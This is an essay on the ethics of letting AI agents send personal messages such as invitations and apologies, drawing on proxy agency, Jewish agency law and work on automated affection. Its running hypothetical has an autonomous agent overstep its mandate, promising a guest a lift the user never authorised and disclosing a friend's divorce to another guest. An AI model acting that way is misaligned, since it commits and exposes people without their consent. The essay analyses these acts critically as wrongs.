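# Whether Delegating a Personal Task to an Agent Changes the Moral Character of the Act

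## What is being asked when an agent sends the invitation

Delegation means having someone or something else do a task that one would otherwise do oneself. For most tasks, such as washing a shirt, it makes no moral difference who does them. Personal tasks seem to be different. An invitation, an apology or a letter of condolence addresses a particular person, and part of its worth may depend on who took the trouble over it. People have handed such tasks to secretaries, relatives and hired writers for centuries. They can now also hand them to AI agents, which are software that takes several steps on a user's behalf, such as choosing, writing and sending messages, with some discretion. The question is whether handing over a personal task changes the moral character of the act. Philosophers have long written about acting through other people, and psychologists have begun to run experiments on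 how senders and recipients judge it.

Suppose Maya wants eight friends at her birthday dinner and asks an AI agent with access to her messages and calendar to invite them. Maya is the sender. Lawyers and philosophers would call her the principal, meaning the person on whose behalf someone else does the task. Tom, who gets one of the eight texts, is a recipient, meaning a person the delegated act addresses. The text arrives under Maya's name, in a thread the two of them have used for years. It is natural to say that Maya has invited him, and also natural for Tom to wonder whether she did once he learns how the text came about. How much reason he has to wonder depends first on how much the agent did.

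### Three degrees of delegation

Sometimes the agent only polishes what a person has written. Maya types "dinner at mine sat 7, its my birthday, pls come", and the software corrects the spelling and makes the sentence a little kinder. The guest list, the occasion and nearly all the words are hers. Spell-checkers have done something similar for decades, and few people object.

The agent may draft the invitations. Maya names the eight friends and the evening, and the agent writes a text to each friend. It learns from her old messages that Tom has just moved, so it opens his text with a question about the new flat. Maya reads each draft, makes any changes she wants and approves it.

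Or the agent may act alone. Maya says only that she would like to have about eight friends round for her birthday. The agent finds a free Saturday in her calendar, works out from her message history who her friends are, picks eight, writes to them, and answers their replies. Priya asks whether she can bring her new partner, and the agent says she can. Maya finds out who is coming when she next looks at her calendar.

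The lines between these are blurry, and drafting is closer to acting alone than it looks. In *AI agents* (2025), an interview with his university, LMU, the philosopher Benjamin Lange worried about a future in which people say "My AI agent suggested it, and I agreed", and framed the worry as a question of who speaks first. Maya speaks first when the agent polishes, but when it drafts, she is responding to a sentence the software has already written. She may consider that sentence carefully or tap "approve" eight times while waiting for a bus, and Tom sees the same message either way.

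In a 2020 paper, Jeffrey Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy defined AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which software changes, extends or generates messages on behalf of one of them. Their examples included autocorrection and the short ready-made replies in email programs. Agents fit this definition, but they also do things it was not designed to describe. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) contrasted earlier software, which helped a person word an email reply, with an agent, which can in theory receive the message, work out what the person might want to say, and send the answer by itself. Lange compared the older language models to oracles that people consult, and agents to a genie that takes a request, breaks it into steps and comes back with the result, without asking the user to confirm each step.

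For an invitation, the most important of these additions may be the choice of guests. Hancock, Naaman and Levy were concerned with messages. But if the agent picks eight of twelve possible guests, the four it passes over get no message, and one of them may have more to complain about than anyone who got one. Agents can also take the initiative. OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, promises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". Such an agent might notice the approaching birthday and propose the dinner, in which case even the idea of having people round would not have been Maya's.

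Lange also objected that the word "agent" suggests an autonomy, or even intentions, that these systems lack. This is a fair warning. Here the word is only the usual name for a kind of software, and using it leaves open whether such software could ever be responsible for anything.

### What "moral character" covers

Whether delegation changes the moral character of an act involves at least four questions. The first is whether the act is permissible for Maya at all. The second is who is responsible for it, and so who has to answer to the guests if the agent gives them the wrong date. The third is what credit the act earns, including whether Maya deserves thanks or praise, and for what. The fourth is what the act expresses to the other person. To Tom, the invitation might express that Maya is fond of him, that she thought of him, or only that there is a spare chair.

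Delegating an invitation can change what it means to the recipient without changing whether it is permissible, who is responsible for it, or how much credit it earns. In one version of the case, Maya types to Tom that dinner is at hers on Saturday and that it won't be the same without him. In another, she tells the agent to ask Tom to dinner on Saturday, the agent offers the same sentence, and she reads and approves it. Each version takes her ten seconds. If Tom knows which happened, so that nobody misleads him, and the agent draws on nothing private in writing the line, Maya may invite him either way. If Saturday turns out to be the wrong day, she owes him an apology in both cases, since she saw the text and let it go out. She earns no significant credit in either, because both take so little effort. But the words about Tom's absence mean something different to him in each case. He can learn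 from the typed text that Maya had that thought about him, and from the approved text that she was content to put her name to it when the software supplied it.

Endorsing an agent's words seems to make delegating a message less different from writing it, but does not remove the difference. People often choose a greeting card because it says what they could not have put into words themselves, and they mean those words when they sign it. Still, endorsement affects only what the text expresses and does not change permission, responsibility or credit.

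Suppose the agent, acting alone, mentions to Priya that Tom is in the middle of a divorce, so that she will know to be tactful. Her invitation may be as warm as any of the eight, but it was wrong to include that sentence, because it shares Tom's news outside the setting in which he disclosed it. Such disclosures are a central concern of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The fault here concerns what is permissible, but it is also unclear who is responsible, since Maya never saw the sentence. A person who calls delegating an invitation "fine" or "wrong" may mean any of these things, so two people who seem to disagree may be answering different questions.

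### How far the practice has spread

The artist Olivia Tai set a purple box on a folding table in a San Francisco park, with a sign saying that everyone has an AI secret, and invited passers-by to confess theirs. Tai has since set up the box at more than twelve other sittings, including some in New York and Denver. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story by Albert Stumm, quotes several of the written confessions. One person had AI write a breakup text. Another used it for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday. A third wrote, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Tai took the word "confession" to imply that people felt at least a little guilty about what they had done but did it anyway.

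The slips in the box cannot show how common the practice is, because people chose whether to write one, and a sign that asks for secrets tends to attract the uses people are uneasy about. Anyone who has AI write to friends and thinks nothing of it had little reason to contribute. The slips do show that the practice extends well beyond scheduling, to courtship and breakups. Most also seem to describe drafting, with a person copying the text from one window to another.

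That last step is now optional. In August 2026 a US radio programme, The Kidd Kraddick Morning Show, put out an item titled *A.I. Will Text Your Friends For You* (2026). The blurb names OpenAI's ChatGPT but no particular feature. It almost certainly refers to the Apple Messages plugin for ChatGPT on Mac, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. The plugin can search a user's old texts, summarize group chats, and draft and send replies, as Sataua reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026). OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT reads messages only when a user's request specifically calls for them. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists the prompts OpenAI suggested to new users. One of them, nearly identical to Maya's, has ChatGPT check the calendar and reply to a named person with some times when the user is free for dinner.

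The radio headline somewhat overstated what the plugin does by default. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that the user ordinarily approves each message before it goes out. Holland & Hart's note to clients, *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, points out that the user can also grant a persistent permission, after which ChatGPT no longer needs approval for every message and its recipients. That single choice would give Maya an agent that acts mostly on its own. She would still have to request the message, but nobody would have to read it before Tom does.

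Other products start closer to that end. In September 2026 Meta launched its agent, Muse, for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or WhatsApp. Ortutay reported that it can send emails, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. She also quoted an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised everyone an agent that would work around the clock to improve a list of things, beginning with "your relationships". Three weeks later OpenAI launched its dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents. They can send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access. At first they came only with a $100-a-month plan. Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that on 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. In September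 2025 Lange had still called it science fiction to get up in the morning and tell an agent "Do my to-dos for the week".

Agents are also now available in the messaging apps where friends talk. *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that since October, subscribers to OpenAI's more expensive plan have been able to text their Dot through iMessage or RCS, the successor to SMS. A subscriber who does this is only texting software, but in group threads it is harder to separate texting software from texting people. *AI Agents You Can Text* (Park, 2026) summarizes a TechCrunch list of agents that people use by text message, some of them made for families, and notes that everyone in a family chat can talk to such an agent and that it may see what they write.

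Launch dates and prices show that these agents are available, but not how many people let one write to their friends. Ortutay ended her report on Muse by asking whether people would actually use it. It is safe to conclude only that being able to make Maya's request is ordinary in late 2026, that it costs about as much each month as a takeaway meal, and that some people already delegate considerably more intimate messages.

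### Older help with personal life

Secretaries answered their employers' letters and remembered their anniversaries long before there was software for it, and shops have long sold cards with the sentiment already printed. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the political philosopher Michael Sandel discussed wedding toasts written to order. He granted that money can buy such a toast, but held that buying it lessens its worth and that it works best on listeners who do not know where it came from. In the same year the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild published *The Outsourced Self*, a study of people who buy and sell help with intimate life, from wedding planners to "nameologists" who advise on what to call a baby. A newsletter essay, *The Outsourced Self, Updated*, retells the book with AI in mind and dwells on why people feel guiltier about outsourcing some tasks than others. Nobody the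 essayist knows would reproach a person for using a laundry service, but some of Hochschild's interviewees felt that paying someone to visit one's elderly father in a nursing home is lazy at best. "My clients outsource patience to me", said one personal assistant, who told Hochschild about making calls for hurried executives, chatting with the receptionist, listening for resentment in the other person's voice and smoothing it over.

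An AI agent differs from these helpers in two ways that matter to Tom. First, he can see that a card's verse is printed, so he can discount it and attend to the signature, but the agent's text looks like any other text from Maya. Second, when Hochschild's assistant phoned someone, a person was being patient, even if that person was not the client. If the agent answers Priya's third question about parking as courteously as her first, it is far from clear that anyone has been patient with her.

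### Two simple answers

One simple answer is that delegation changes nothing, because the sender is still the author. Maya wanted her friends there, she started the agent, and it is her dinner. On this view the agent is a writing tool, like a pen. Companies that sell agents have an obvious interest in this view, and one heading in OpenAI's launch announcement reads "Dots are an extension of you". The view is very plausible when the agent only polishes what Maya wrote. It is harder to defend when the agent acts alone, since Maya may then count as the author of sentences she has never read, addressed to guests she did not pick. The two versions of Tom's invitation are already evidence against the claim that delegation never changes anything, because Maya was the sender of both and they did not express quite the same thing.

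The opposite answer is that delegation always empties a personal act, because the point of such an act is that the person does it. The guilt on Tai's slips fits this view. So does a remark that Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, made to the Associated Press: people want effort from their friends because it signals investment in the relationship. Yet Claessens and Tai both allowed for exceptions, such as a couple without a shared native language who use AI to understand each other better. It would be odd to call their messages empty. An invitation also has a practical purpose, which is largely achieved when eight people turn up at the right house on the right evening. Some obligations may have to be met personally, but telling Tom the address does not seem to be one of them. He needs the correct address, and it is hard to see why he should care who typed it.

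## When an act done through another counts as one's own

Tom may not care who typed the address, but he may still want to know whether Maya invited him. That depends on when one person's act counts as another's. Lawyers have needed rules about this for as long as people have sent others to buy, sell and marry on their behalf. Philosophers have tried to explain why the rules work, but they and the lawyers had almost only human go-betweens in mind.

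### How a friend's signature sells a house

A homeowner who will be abroad when her house is sold can give a friend a power of attorney, a document that allows the friend to act for her in legal matters. When the friend signs the papers, the owner has sold her house. In *Proxy Agency*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2017) uses cases like this to explain how the act of a proxy, here the friend, can under the right conditions count as something another person has done.

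The friend's signature can sell the house only in a society that has the role of attorney. Ludwig compares such roles to chess pieces. A piece of carved wood is a king only because two players treat it as one, in a game whose rules give kings something to do. Ludwig calls this a status function, meaning a function that a thing can perform only because the people dealing with it accept that it has it. Banknotes have status functions too. So do judges, professors and people who hold a power of attorney, but Ludwig calls theirs status roles because they carry them out by acting and deciding, which a chess king never does.

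The owner also has to appoint this particular friend to the role. Ludwig regards authorisation as the key to the mechanism because it is how the owner herself takes part in the act. She may be asleep when the friend signs, but her earlier authorisation makes the signature count. By contrast, someone who talks a neighbour into selling his house helps bring about the sale but does not sell anything himself.

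When the friend then signs as the owner's proxy, and the buyer accepts her as one, the friend has signed and the owner has sold. Ludwig thinks the mechanism is hard to see when the same verb describes what both parties do, as when a company announces layoffs because its spokesperson announces them.

In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig argues that the account also covers speech. In 2017 Barack Obama denied, through his spokesman Kevin Lewis, that he or any White House official under him had ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Lewis was not giving his own opinion. For the denial to be Obama's, Obama had to authorise Lewis, and the audience had to know that Lewis was a spokesman and understand how spokespeople work. The arrangement is meant to commit the principal to a statement as if he had made it in person, so any dishonesty is the principal's too. Richard Nixon's spokesman may well have disbelieved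 a denial he gave on Nixon's behalf, but Ludwig holds that if it was a lie, it was Nixon's.

Lewis read out a prepared statement, but many proxies have to decide things for themselves, which complicates the account. An investor might give someone a power of attorney to manage her portfolio as that person thinks best. Ludwig says that the investor buys and sells whatever her proxy does, but that she doesn't buy those particular shares intentionally, since she has never heard of them. She intentionally has her investments managed. If the account carries over to software, and Maya's agent picks the guests, then Maya has invited Tom, but not intentionally. She intentionally had about eight friends round, and a guest would find that distinction harder to accept than an investor would.

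### Extending a person and merely representing her

A court-appointed guardian can buy and sell property in a child's name, but nobody would say that the child is trading in property. Ludwig concludes that the guardian is not a proxy, because the child never authorised anyone. A friend who defends Maya when others speak badly of her acts on her behalf in a still looser sense, by supporting her, which *Acting on behalf of another* distinguishes from representing her.

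The philosopher Grace Paterson draws a similar distinction in *Proxies as extending agents*, a talk abstract from the Czech Academy of Sciences. Her examples include a person who votes on behalf of a sick colleague at a meeting and an agent who bids for a client at an auction. In some such cases, she argues, the person represented has acted through the representative, whose work extends that person's agency somewhat as a tool or a partner in a joint task might. Other cases involve only a weaker kind of representation. Paterson then asks what a proxy who extends someone's agency must do to keep that person from being alienated from the act.

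In *Group speakers*, Paterson (2019) considers a union negotiator who accepts an offer whose terms the members have not yet seen. The members cannot have intended to accept it, because they did not know there would be anything to accept. Still, the acceptance is theirs, and they have to go through with the deal. Paterson infers that a speaker is whoever has a certain responsibility for the words, even if the intention behind them was someone else's. She borrows a comparison from the philosopher William Alston, who likened the speaker to a department head who answers for subordinates' work. Authorising a proxy means taking on this responsibility in advance.

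She calls a person who willingly takes the responsibility a major speaker. A minor speaker has the responsibility only because an outside authority assigned it to her, as when the state lets a third party sign a contract for her. A minor speaker may admit that the contract binds her and still reasonably search it for loopholes, because she doesn't want to be bound by it.

Maya might feel something like this even though nobody forced an agent on her. She opens her thread with Priya and finds a friendly exchange about Priya's new partner, written for her in a fair imitation of her style. She accepted responsibility for the exchange when she authorised the agent, but that could not make her feel she had taken part in it. An agent could probably reduce this estrangement by staying close to what Maya would have said and by letting her change its replies before it sends them. But both measures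 bring her back into the conversation, which is some of the work she wanted to avoid.

### Acts that resist a stand-in

Common lawyers express the general idea in the Latin maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which means that whoever acts through another acts in person. The maxim holds for buying, selling, hiring and most other business, but not for everything. In Ludwig's example, a man who gets someone else to butter his bread has caused the bread to have butter on it, but he has not buttered it, because the verb applies only to the person who spreads the butter.

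Lawyers usually count testifying, making a will and voting among the exceptions, though for different reasons. A witness cannot send a friend to court to describe a crash that only she saw, because a lawyer who cross-examined him would learn only what she had told him. No change in the rules of evidence would give him her knowledge. Wills are less clear. In England a person too weak to hold a pen can have someone sign her will in her presence and at her direction, but even the widest power of attorney does not allow its holder to make a will for her. One good reason is that by the time anyone disputes a will, its maker is dead and cannot say what she wanted. The limit on voting looks like a matter of local choice. British voters can appoint a proxy for a general election, American voters generally cannot, and shareholders routinely vote by proxy.

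Marriage is a useful test because it seems as personal as an act can be. *Proxy Marriages*, a 1957 article by the Ontario lawyer Francis Carter, listed Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and many Latin American countries as places where a person could marry through a stand-in. Mexico allowed both parties to be absent. Immigrants to Canada were using these laws to marry sweethearts they had left behind. A proxy wedding held in England would have been void, because English law required the couple to attend. But in *Apt v. Apt* (1948) the English courts upheld the marriage of a woman living in England who had given someone a power of attorney to represent her at her wedding in Argentina. The court reasoned that the law of the place where a wedding is held governs the method of giving consent, "as distinguished from the fact of consent".

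This suggests that the limit is only partly a matter of convention. Each country decides whether the bride must say the words herself, and their rules differ. But the woman in *Apt v. Apt* had already chosen her husband, and her proxy only said yes for her. No legislature could make it possible to consummate a marriage through a proxy. Carter also quotes an American court, in an immigration case, that was startled to find one of the plaintiff's letters claiming that a proxy marriage had been "consummated by proxy".

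Even the fact of consent is partly a legal construction. Suppose the groom revokes the power of attorney, but neither his bride nor his proxy learns of it before the ceremony. Carter reports that in many European countries he would still be married, and that the court in *Apt v. Apt* took the law of Argentina to be the same and was prepared to follow it. Yet revocation, as Carter observes, seems to have a great deal to do with the fact of consent. These laws put the bride's reasonable reliance ahead of the groom's actual wishes. Carter nevertheless expected some Canadian judges to reject proxy marriage altogether, on the ground that taking part in a wedding is too personal to delegate.

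An invitation is much easier to delegate than a wedding vow, but the example of marriage suggests asking whether the agent handling Maya's invitation only conveyed a choice she had made or also made the choice.

### The Jewish law of agency

The rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, discussed delegation in unusual detail. Much of the discussion is in Kiddushin, the tractate on betrothal, from folio 41a to 42b. Its governing principle, at 41b in Sefaria's translation, is that "the legal status of a person's agent is like that of himself". This is very close to the Latin maxim, but the rabbis added qualifications that distinguish issues the maxim does not.

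The discussion opens at 41a with a rule that a man may betroth a woman himself or through an agent, and a woman may likewise accept in person or through one. The rabbis ask why the rule mentions "himself", since a man who can act through an agent can obviously act in person. In the version on Sefaria, Rav Yosef answers that both ways are valid but that it is better to perform a commandment oneself. He cites two scholars who prepared Sabbath food themselves when they could have left it to others: Rav Safra singed the animal's head, and Rava salted the fish. Later authorities debated how widely to apply this preference, and Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Mitzva Bo Yeter Mi-beshlucho* mentions that the Yad David confined it to the cases the Talmud names.

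An authenticity-based obligation is a duty that a person can meet only by acting personally. Rav Yosef's preference is weaker, because the agent's act does fulfil the commandment. On this view, Maya's delegated invitation can be entirely hers even if she would have done better to write it herself. Someone who feels uneasy about the agent can still accept that she invited Tom.

For betrothal, the rabbis add a further reason to appear in person. At 41a they report a ruling that a man must not betroth a woman before he has seen her, in case he later finds her repulsive and so breaks the commandment to love his neighbour as himself. Staying away can therefore harm the woman, because the man commits to her without learning what he would have learned by seeing her. Betrothal through an agent remained legally valid, though according to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Agency, Law of*, Jews gave up the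 practice long ago.

The rabbis also considered how an agent should use discretion. A landowner tells his agent to set aside the priests' portion of the harvest without saying how much. At 41a, the agent has to follow the owner's disposition. A generous man would give a fortieth and a mean one a sixtieth, and if the agent does not know the owner's disposition, he should give a fiftieth. Designers of AI agents face much the same problem when a user's instructions don't cover a decision. A fairly good answer is for the agent to do what the user would do or, if it doesn't know, to choose something moderate.

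An agent's authority is also implicitly limited to acting for the principal's benefit. In Hadran's *Kiddushin 42* (42b), Rava considers brothers who divide an inheritance, one of them through an agent who accepts slightly too little. A brother who had bargained for himself would have to accept a small shortfall, but the one who sent an agent can undo the division by telling him, "I sent you to act for my benefit and not to my detriment." The Jewish Encyclopedia adds two refinements that will matter for Maya. A principal who agrees beforehand to whatever the agent may arrange is bound by bad bargains as firmly as by good ones. And the implied limit protects a principal only against people who knew they were dealing with an agent.

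The best-known restriction is that there is no agency for wrongdoing. If Reuven asks Shimon to commit a sin and Shimon does so, the sin is Shimon's. The reason given at 42b is a rhetorical question: when the words of the master conflict with those of the student, whose should one obey? Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* explains that the master is God and the student is the human being who made the request, so Shimon should have known to obey God. The rabbis recognised exceptions, including the misuse of property consecrated to the Temple, where the sender is guilty if the agent follows instructions.

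This reasoning works only for an agent who can understand both masters and choose between them. The rabbis recognized this limit when they discussed a man who sends someone else with a fire that then does damage. If the carrier is competent, only the carrier is liable. If the carrier is a child or another person whom the law held to lack reason, a class that then included deaf-mutes, no human court will punish the sender. He is still liable under the laws of Heaven because, according to Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 5*, he was careless in sending the fire that way. So a sender is more responsible, at least before Heaven, when his go-between could not have refused.

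According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, people in this class could not bind a principal as a full agent could, but they could serve as messengers, carrying money or goods to someone who had expressly agreed to receive them that way. The distinction makes sense because striking a bargain, unlike carrying a purse, requires judgement about what the principal would want.

### Pen, messenger or proxy

An AI agent might be like Maya's pen, her messenger or her proxy, depending on what she has left for it to do. When it corrects her spelling, it is like a pen. When it drafts a text that she reads and approves, it is like a messenger when it sends the text, even though it helped write it, because it delivers words she has settled on. Neither case requires the software to have authority of its own.

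Once the agent chooses the guests and answers their questions, only the third comparison, to a proxy, describes the work. When Priya asks about her partner, the agent has to decide what to say, which a pen cannot do and a messenger may not be allowed to do. But an AI agent differs from a proxy in other ways. Ludwig's proxies accept their roles and act in them intentionally, and it is doubtful that software does either. The rabbis required an agent who could have refused. AI models do decline some requests, but they do so because their developers trained them to, and no court could hold a model responsible for failing to decline.

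*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) goes further, arguing that large language models, the systems behind today's agents, cannot learn causal relations, so cannot understand other minds, so cannot assert or promise anything. The first step is a sweeping claim, and anyone who rejects it can reject the rest. But the doubts about the agent as proxy do not depend on that claim, because a system might understand Tom very well and still be unable to take on a role or answer for how it performed that role.

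A simpler problem would remain even if the software were a perfectly good proxy. Tom does not think he is hearing from Maya's representative, so the arrangement fails the condition that the audience know about it. Ludwig points out that a spokesperson speaks as herself. If Kevin Lewis had said that "neither I nor any White House official under me" ordered surveillance, listeners would have taken "I" to mean Kevin Lewis. Maya's agent, however, uses "I" to mean Maya. A secretary acts openly as a proxy when she writes "Maya asks me to say that dinner is at seven", but not when she imitates Maya's handwriting, even with Maya's permission.

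So an agent acting alone has a proxy's discretion and roughly a messenger's standing, but its messages look as if the person it acts for wrote them. This hardly matters for most of what it writes. Maya wanted the dinner, the agent gave the right date, and she would endorse every word. It begins to matter when the agent commits her to something.

### The promised lift

Tom replies that he would love to come, but his last train leaves at half past ten. The agent tells him not to worry about the train, because "I'll drive you home." Tom thanks her. Maya has never thought about how Tom will get home, and she intends to drink wine at her birthday. Does the promise bind Maya?

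The philosopher Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots produce commitments that nobody owns. A responsibility gap arises when someone should take the blame or answer for something, but nobody seems to be the right person to do so. The usual examples are accidents involving self-driving cars. Löhr thinks the gap is clearer in speech, because a promise creates an obligation to a particular person. If a neighbour promises to mow someone's lawn and forgets, the owner of the lawn can hold it against him in a way that passers-by cannot. It is hard to make sense of a promise that nobody owes to anybody.

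Löhr imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that adapts to its user over many months. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, then fails to. Neither Amazon, which sold the device, nor the engineers controlled what it said or can explain why it failed. If the user asks for an explanation, Amazon can fairly reply that the device is working properly and still learning. Löhr accepts that the device is Amazon's proxy when a customer orders chocolate through it, since Amazon then owes the customer chocolate, but he denies that Amazon has made every promise the device utters. People must then either extend their idea of responsibility to cover the chatbot, which Löhr prefers, or conclude that chatbots do not really speak and that nobody has words for what they do.

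Löhr is arguing against philosophers who would assign a chatbot's words to its makers or owners. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) describes this proxy view as one of two influential ways out of the problem. The other treats what chatbots say as a kind of fiction. Löhr's objection to the proxy view is strong when the words would be assigned to a distant company. But in all his examples the chatbot is talking to its own user, whereas Maya's agent talks to someone else, in Maya's name and at her request. If Tom is still on her sofa at midnight, telling him that the software is still learning would not help him. Extending responsibility to the agent would not help him much either, because the agent has no car and the closest it could come to keeping its word would be to order a taxi on Maya's card.

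Maya filled the gap for much of what the agent writes when she authorised it. She asked it to arrange a dinner and deal with the replies, so if it tells Priya that her partner is welcome, Maya has said so and should lay another place. This holds even if she does not control what the agent writes. Ludwig's investor cannot predict her proxy's trades and Paterson's union cannot predict its negotiator's answer, but both have to honour the result.

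The lift is different because Maya did not authorise anything of the kind. Ludwig holds that a principal can disavow whatever goes beyond the proxy's authority, and also any detail more specific than what the principal had in mind. He admits that the limits of an authority are often vague, as they are here. Helping guests to attend is arguably part of inviting them, and telling Tom where to park would fall well within the agent's authority. But offering to drive him home takes up Maya's evening and means she can't drink the wine. Like the brother in the inheritance case, she could protest that she sent the agent to act for her benefit. Her position would be weaker if she had told it to agree to whatever her friends needed. Merely allowing it to send messages without her approval should not count as such a broad authorisation, because that permission concerns whether she checks its words,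 not what she is willing to undertake.

Paterson's account reveals a second problem with the reply. She allows the speaker and the person with the intention to be different people, but she does not suggest that a speech act needs no intention at all. A human secretary who rashly offers Tom a lift at least means to commit her employer. Maya meant nothing about a lift, and perhaps the software cannot mean anything in the required way. If so, nobody intended to promise Tom anything, and Löhr is right that what appeared on Tom's screen was, in one sense, nobody's promise.

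Tom could not have known any of this, because the text came from Maya's number and used the word "I". In the Jewish law of agency, a principal cannot invoke the agent's limits against someone who did not know there was an agent. The proxy-marriage laws that protect an unsuspecting bride follow the same reasoning. English contract law would not help Maya either, since it generally interprets words as a reasonable person would. Maya's obligation to Tom can arise without a promise, because she arranged for software to write to him as if it were her, and he made plans based on what it wrote.

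What she owes Tom on this basis depends on when she finds out. Suppose she reads the thread on Thursday and tells him at once that the offer was a mistake. He can book a taxi or stay with a friend, and she owes him an apology and perhaps some help with the arrangements. If she had made the promise herself, telling him on Thursday would not have been enough, because only he could have released her from it. If she finds out on Saturday night, after the last train has gone, she owes him nearly as much as if she had promised herself. She has to get him home, by staying sober if it is not too late, and otherwise by paying for the taxi.

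Maya could also make the promise her own. Paterson describes someone who returns from the restroom to find that a friend has ordered dinner for her. She could find this presumptuous, but she accepts the order as if she had placed it herself. Paterson calls this accommodation, and it is common between people who know each other well. If Maya reads the offer, likes the idea and decides to skip the wine, Tom has a promise from her. Silence may have the same effect. Ludwig suggests that in many settings a principal who knows what her proxy said, and has had a chance to disavow it, endorses it by default. So if Maya sees the offer on Thursday and says nothing, she can hardly disown it on Saturday.

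Ludwig adds that endorsing a proxy's words afterwards does not make it true that the principal intended them all along. Maya can drive Tom home and mean it, but if he asks in the car what made her think of his train, the only honest answer is that she didn't think of it. It is harder to say who is to blame when a delegated message does real damage because, as Garcia-Godinez notes, a principal is not automatically responsible for everything a proxy does on her behalf.

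## Whether an apology, affection or care can be handed over

If Maya discovers on Thursday that her agent has promised Tom a lift, she will have to withdraw the offer and apologise. The agent could write that message too. It might draft something warm and specific, with an acknowledgement that Tom had planned his evening around the lift and an offer to pay for a taxi. Sending the message would commit Maya to paying for the taxi, just as an earlier message committed her to feeding Priya's partner, but it is less clear that Maya would have apologised. Many people think that an apology, a show of affection or an attempt to comfort a friend is worth little unless the person does it themselves. Philosophers explain this in several ways and disagree about how much of the work can be delegated.

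### Automated affection

In 2014 a new phone app called Romantimatic reminded its users to text their partners and supplied messages such as "I love you" for them to send. The philosopher Evan Selinger, in *The Outsourced Lover* (2014), noticed that the app came with a single tip, which was that users should maybe not mention it to their partners. BroApp, which may have been a joke, automated men's texts to their girlfriends so that the men could spend more time with their friends. Selinger objected to such apps in several articles, and John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, reconstructs two arguments from them. One concerns deception:

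1. It is bad to deceive people in personal relationships.
2. Automated messaging services encourage people to do this.
3. Therefore, these services are bad.

Danaher doubts that deception is always bad, since white lies sometimes help to keep a couple together. He also doubts that a message is deceptive merely because software sends it. He imagines asking an assistant on Monday to send his partner affectionate texts at three random times during the week. If he dictated the texts and they truthfully convey his feelings, he thinks he need not be deceiving her.

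The random times make this example less innocent than it looks. If "thinking of you" arrives at 3.17 on Wednesday, his partner will probably assume that he was thinking of her on Wednesday afternoon. A text that came at nine every morning would be less likely to mislead her. Still, he could tell her about the schedule, and then there would be no deception. If she found the texts less touching once she knew, something else must have been wrong with them. Selinger's other argument offers an explanation:

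1. Some messages are valuable mainly because the sender is expressing a feeling consciously and deliberately, at that moment.
2. Automated services produce messages that nobody is expressing in this way.
3. Therefore, these services undermine the real value of such messages.

Danaher takes this much more seriously. He concedes that it is about "as close to an in-principle objection" to AI assistants as anyone is likely to get, because taking over mental work is what assistants do. But he argues that it applies only when an act is valuable mainly because someone performs it with attention. When friends split a restaurant bill, they want the right figure and don't mind who does the arithmetic. Many messages are valuable both for the attention behind them and for their result. If someone says "I love you" across a table, a text hours later may not be an adequate reply. On another day, it may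 matter only that the words are sincere and make the other person happy. For mixed cases, Danaher advises against letting the assistant take over completely, so that the sender is present at least some of the time.

Danaher also points out that people often say "love you too" without thinking, so if a lack of conscious attention spoils an automated message, it should spoil a habitual one as well. He considers three replies to this puzzle: that thoughtless habits are just as bad, that people control their habits better than they control a company's software, and that long-established human ways deserve the benefit of the doubt. He settles on none of them and concludes that the puzzle weakens the objection somewhat. But the habit also differs from the app in how it begins and ends. A couple usually acquire it by saying the words many times and meaning them, and when the feeling goes, the words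 tend to sound hollow or stop, whereas the app would keep sending messages on schedule.

The demand that the sender be present "at that moment" also seems too strong. A letter may arrive a week after it was written, when the writer has turned to other things, but the reader still values it because the writer sat down and thought about her. Danaher's partner could likewise value his texts if he thought about her when he dictated them on Monday. On this view, the sender has to be present only when composing the message. Davide Battisti, a philosopher at the University of Bergamo, defends a standard close to this one.

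### Jamie's peace with Kia

Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, arguing. Jamie pastes the messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it generates and sends them to Kia. The replies match Jamie's intentions perfectly and are better than anything Jamie could have written. They persuade Kia and end the fight. Battisti expects many people to feel that Jamie has done something wrong, and he considers three explanations but finds them incomplete.

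Jamie may have been wrong to conceal the use of ChatGPT, but that may not be the main problem, since Kia might still have been unhappy if Jamie had told her. Battisti compares a student who cheats in an exam with hidden notes, where hiding the notes is not the main wrong. Laziness may not be the problem either. Jamie may have worked quite hard with ChatGPT, and nobody blames people who are so good at making up after an argument that they hardly have to try. Nor does using ChatGPT necessarily show that Jamie doesn't care enough about the relationship. People who feel insecure about expressing themselves may turn to it precisely because they do care, and they are showing more commitment than a partner who avoids every argument.

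These examples show that none of the three explanations covers every case, though concealment, laziness and indifference may still be harmful. A reader who learns that Jamie was open, worked hard and cared a great deal may find little left to object to. Battisti allows, when discussing effort, that good intentions and full disclosure could make Jamie's behaviour appropriate all things considered. His own explanation therefore has to rest on something that would still be missing even then.

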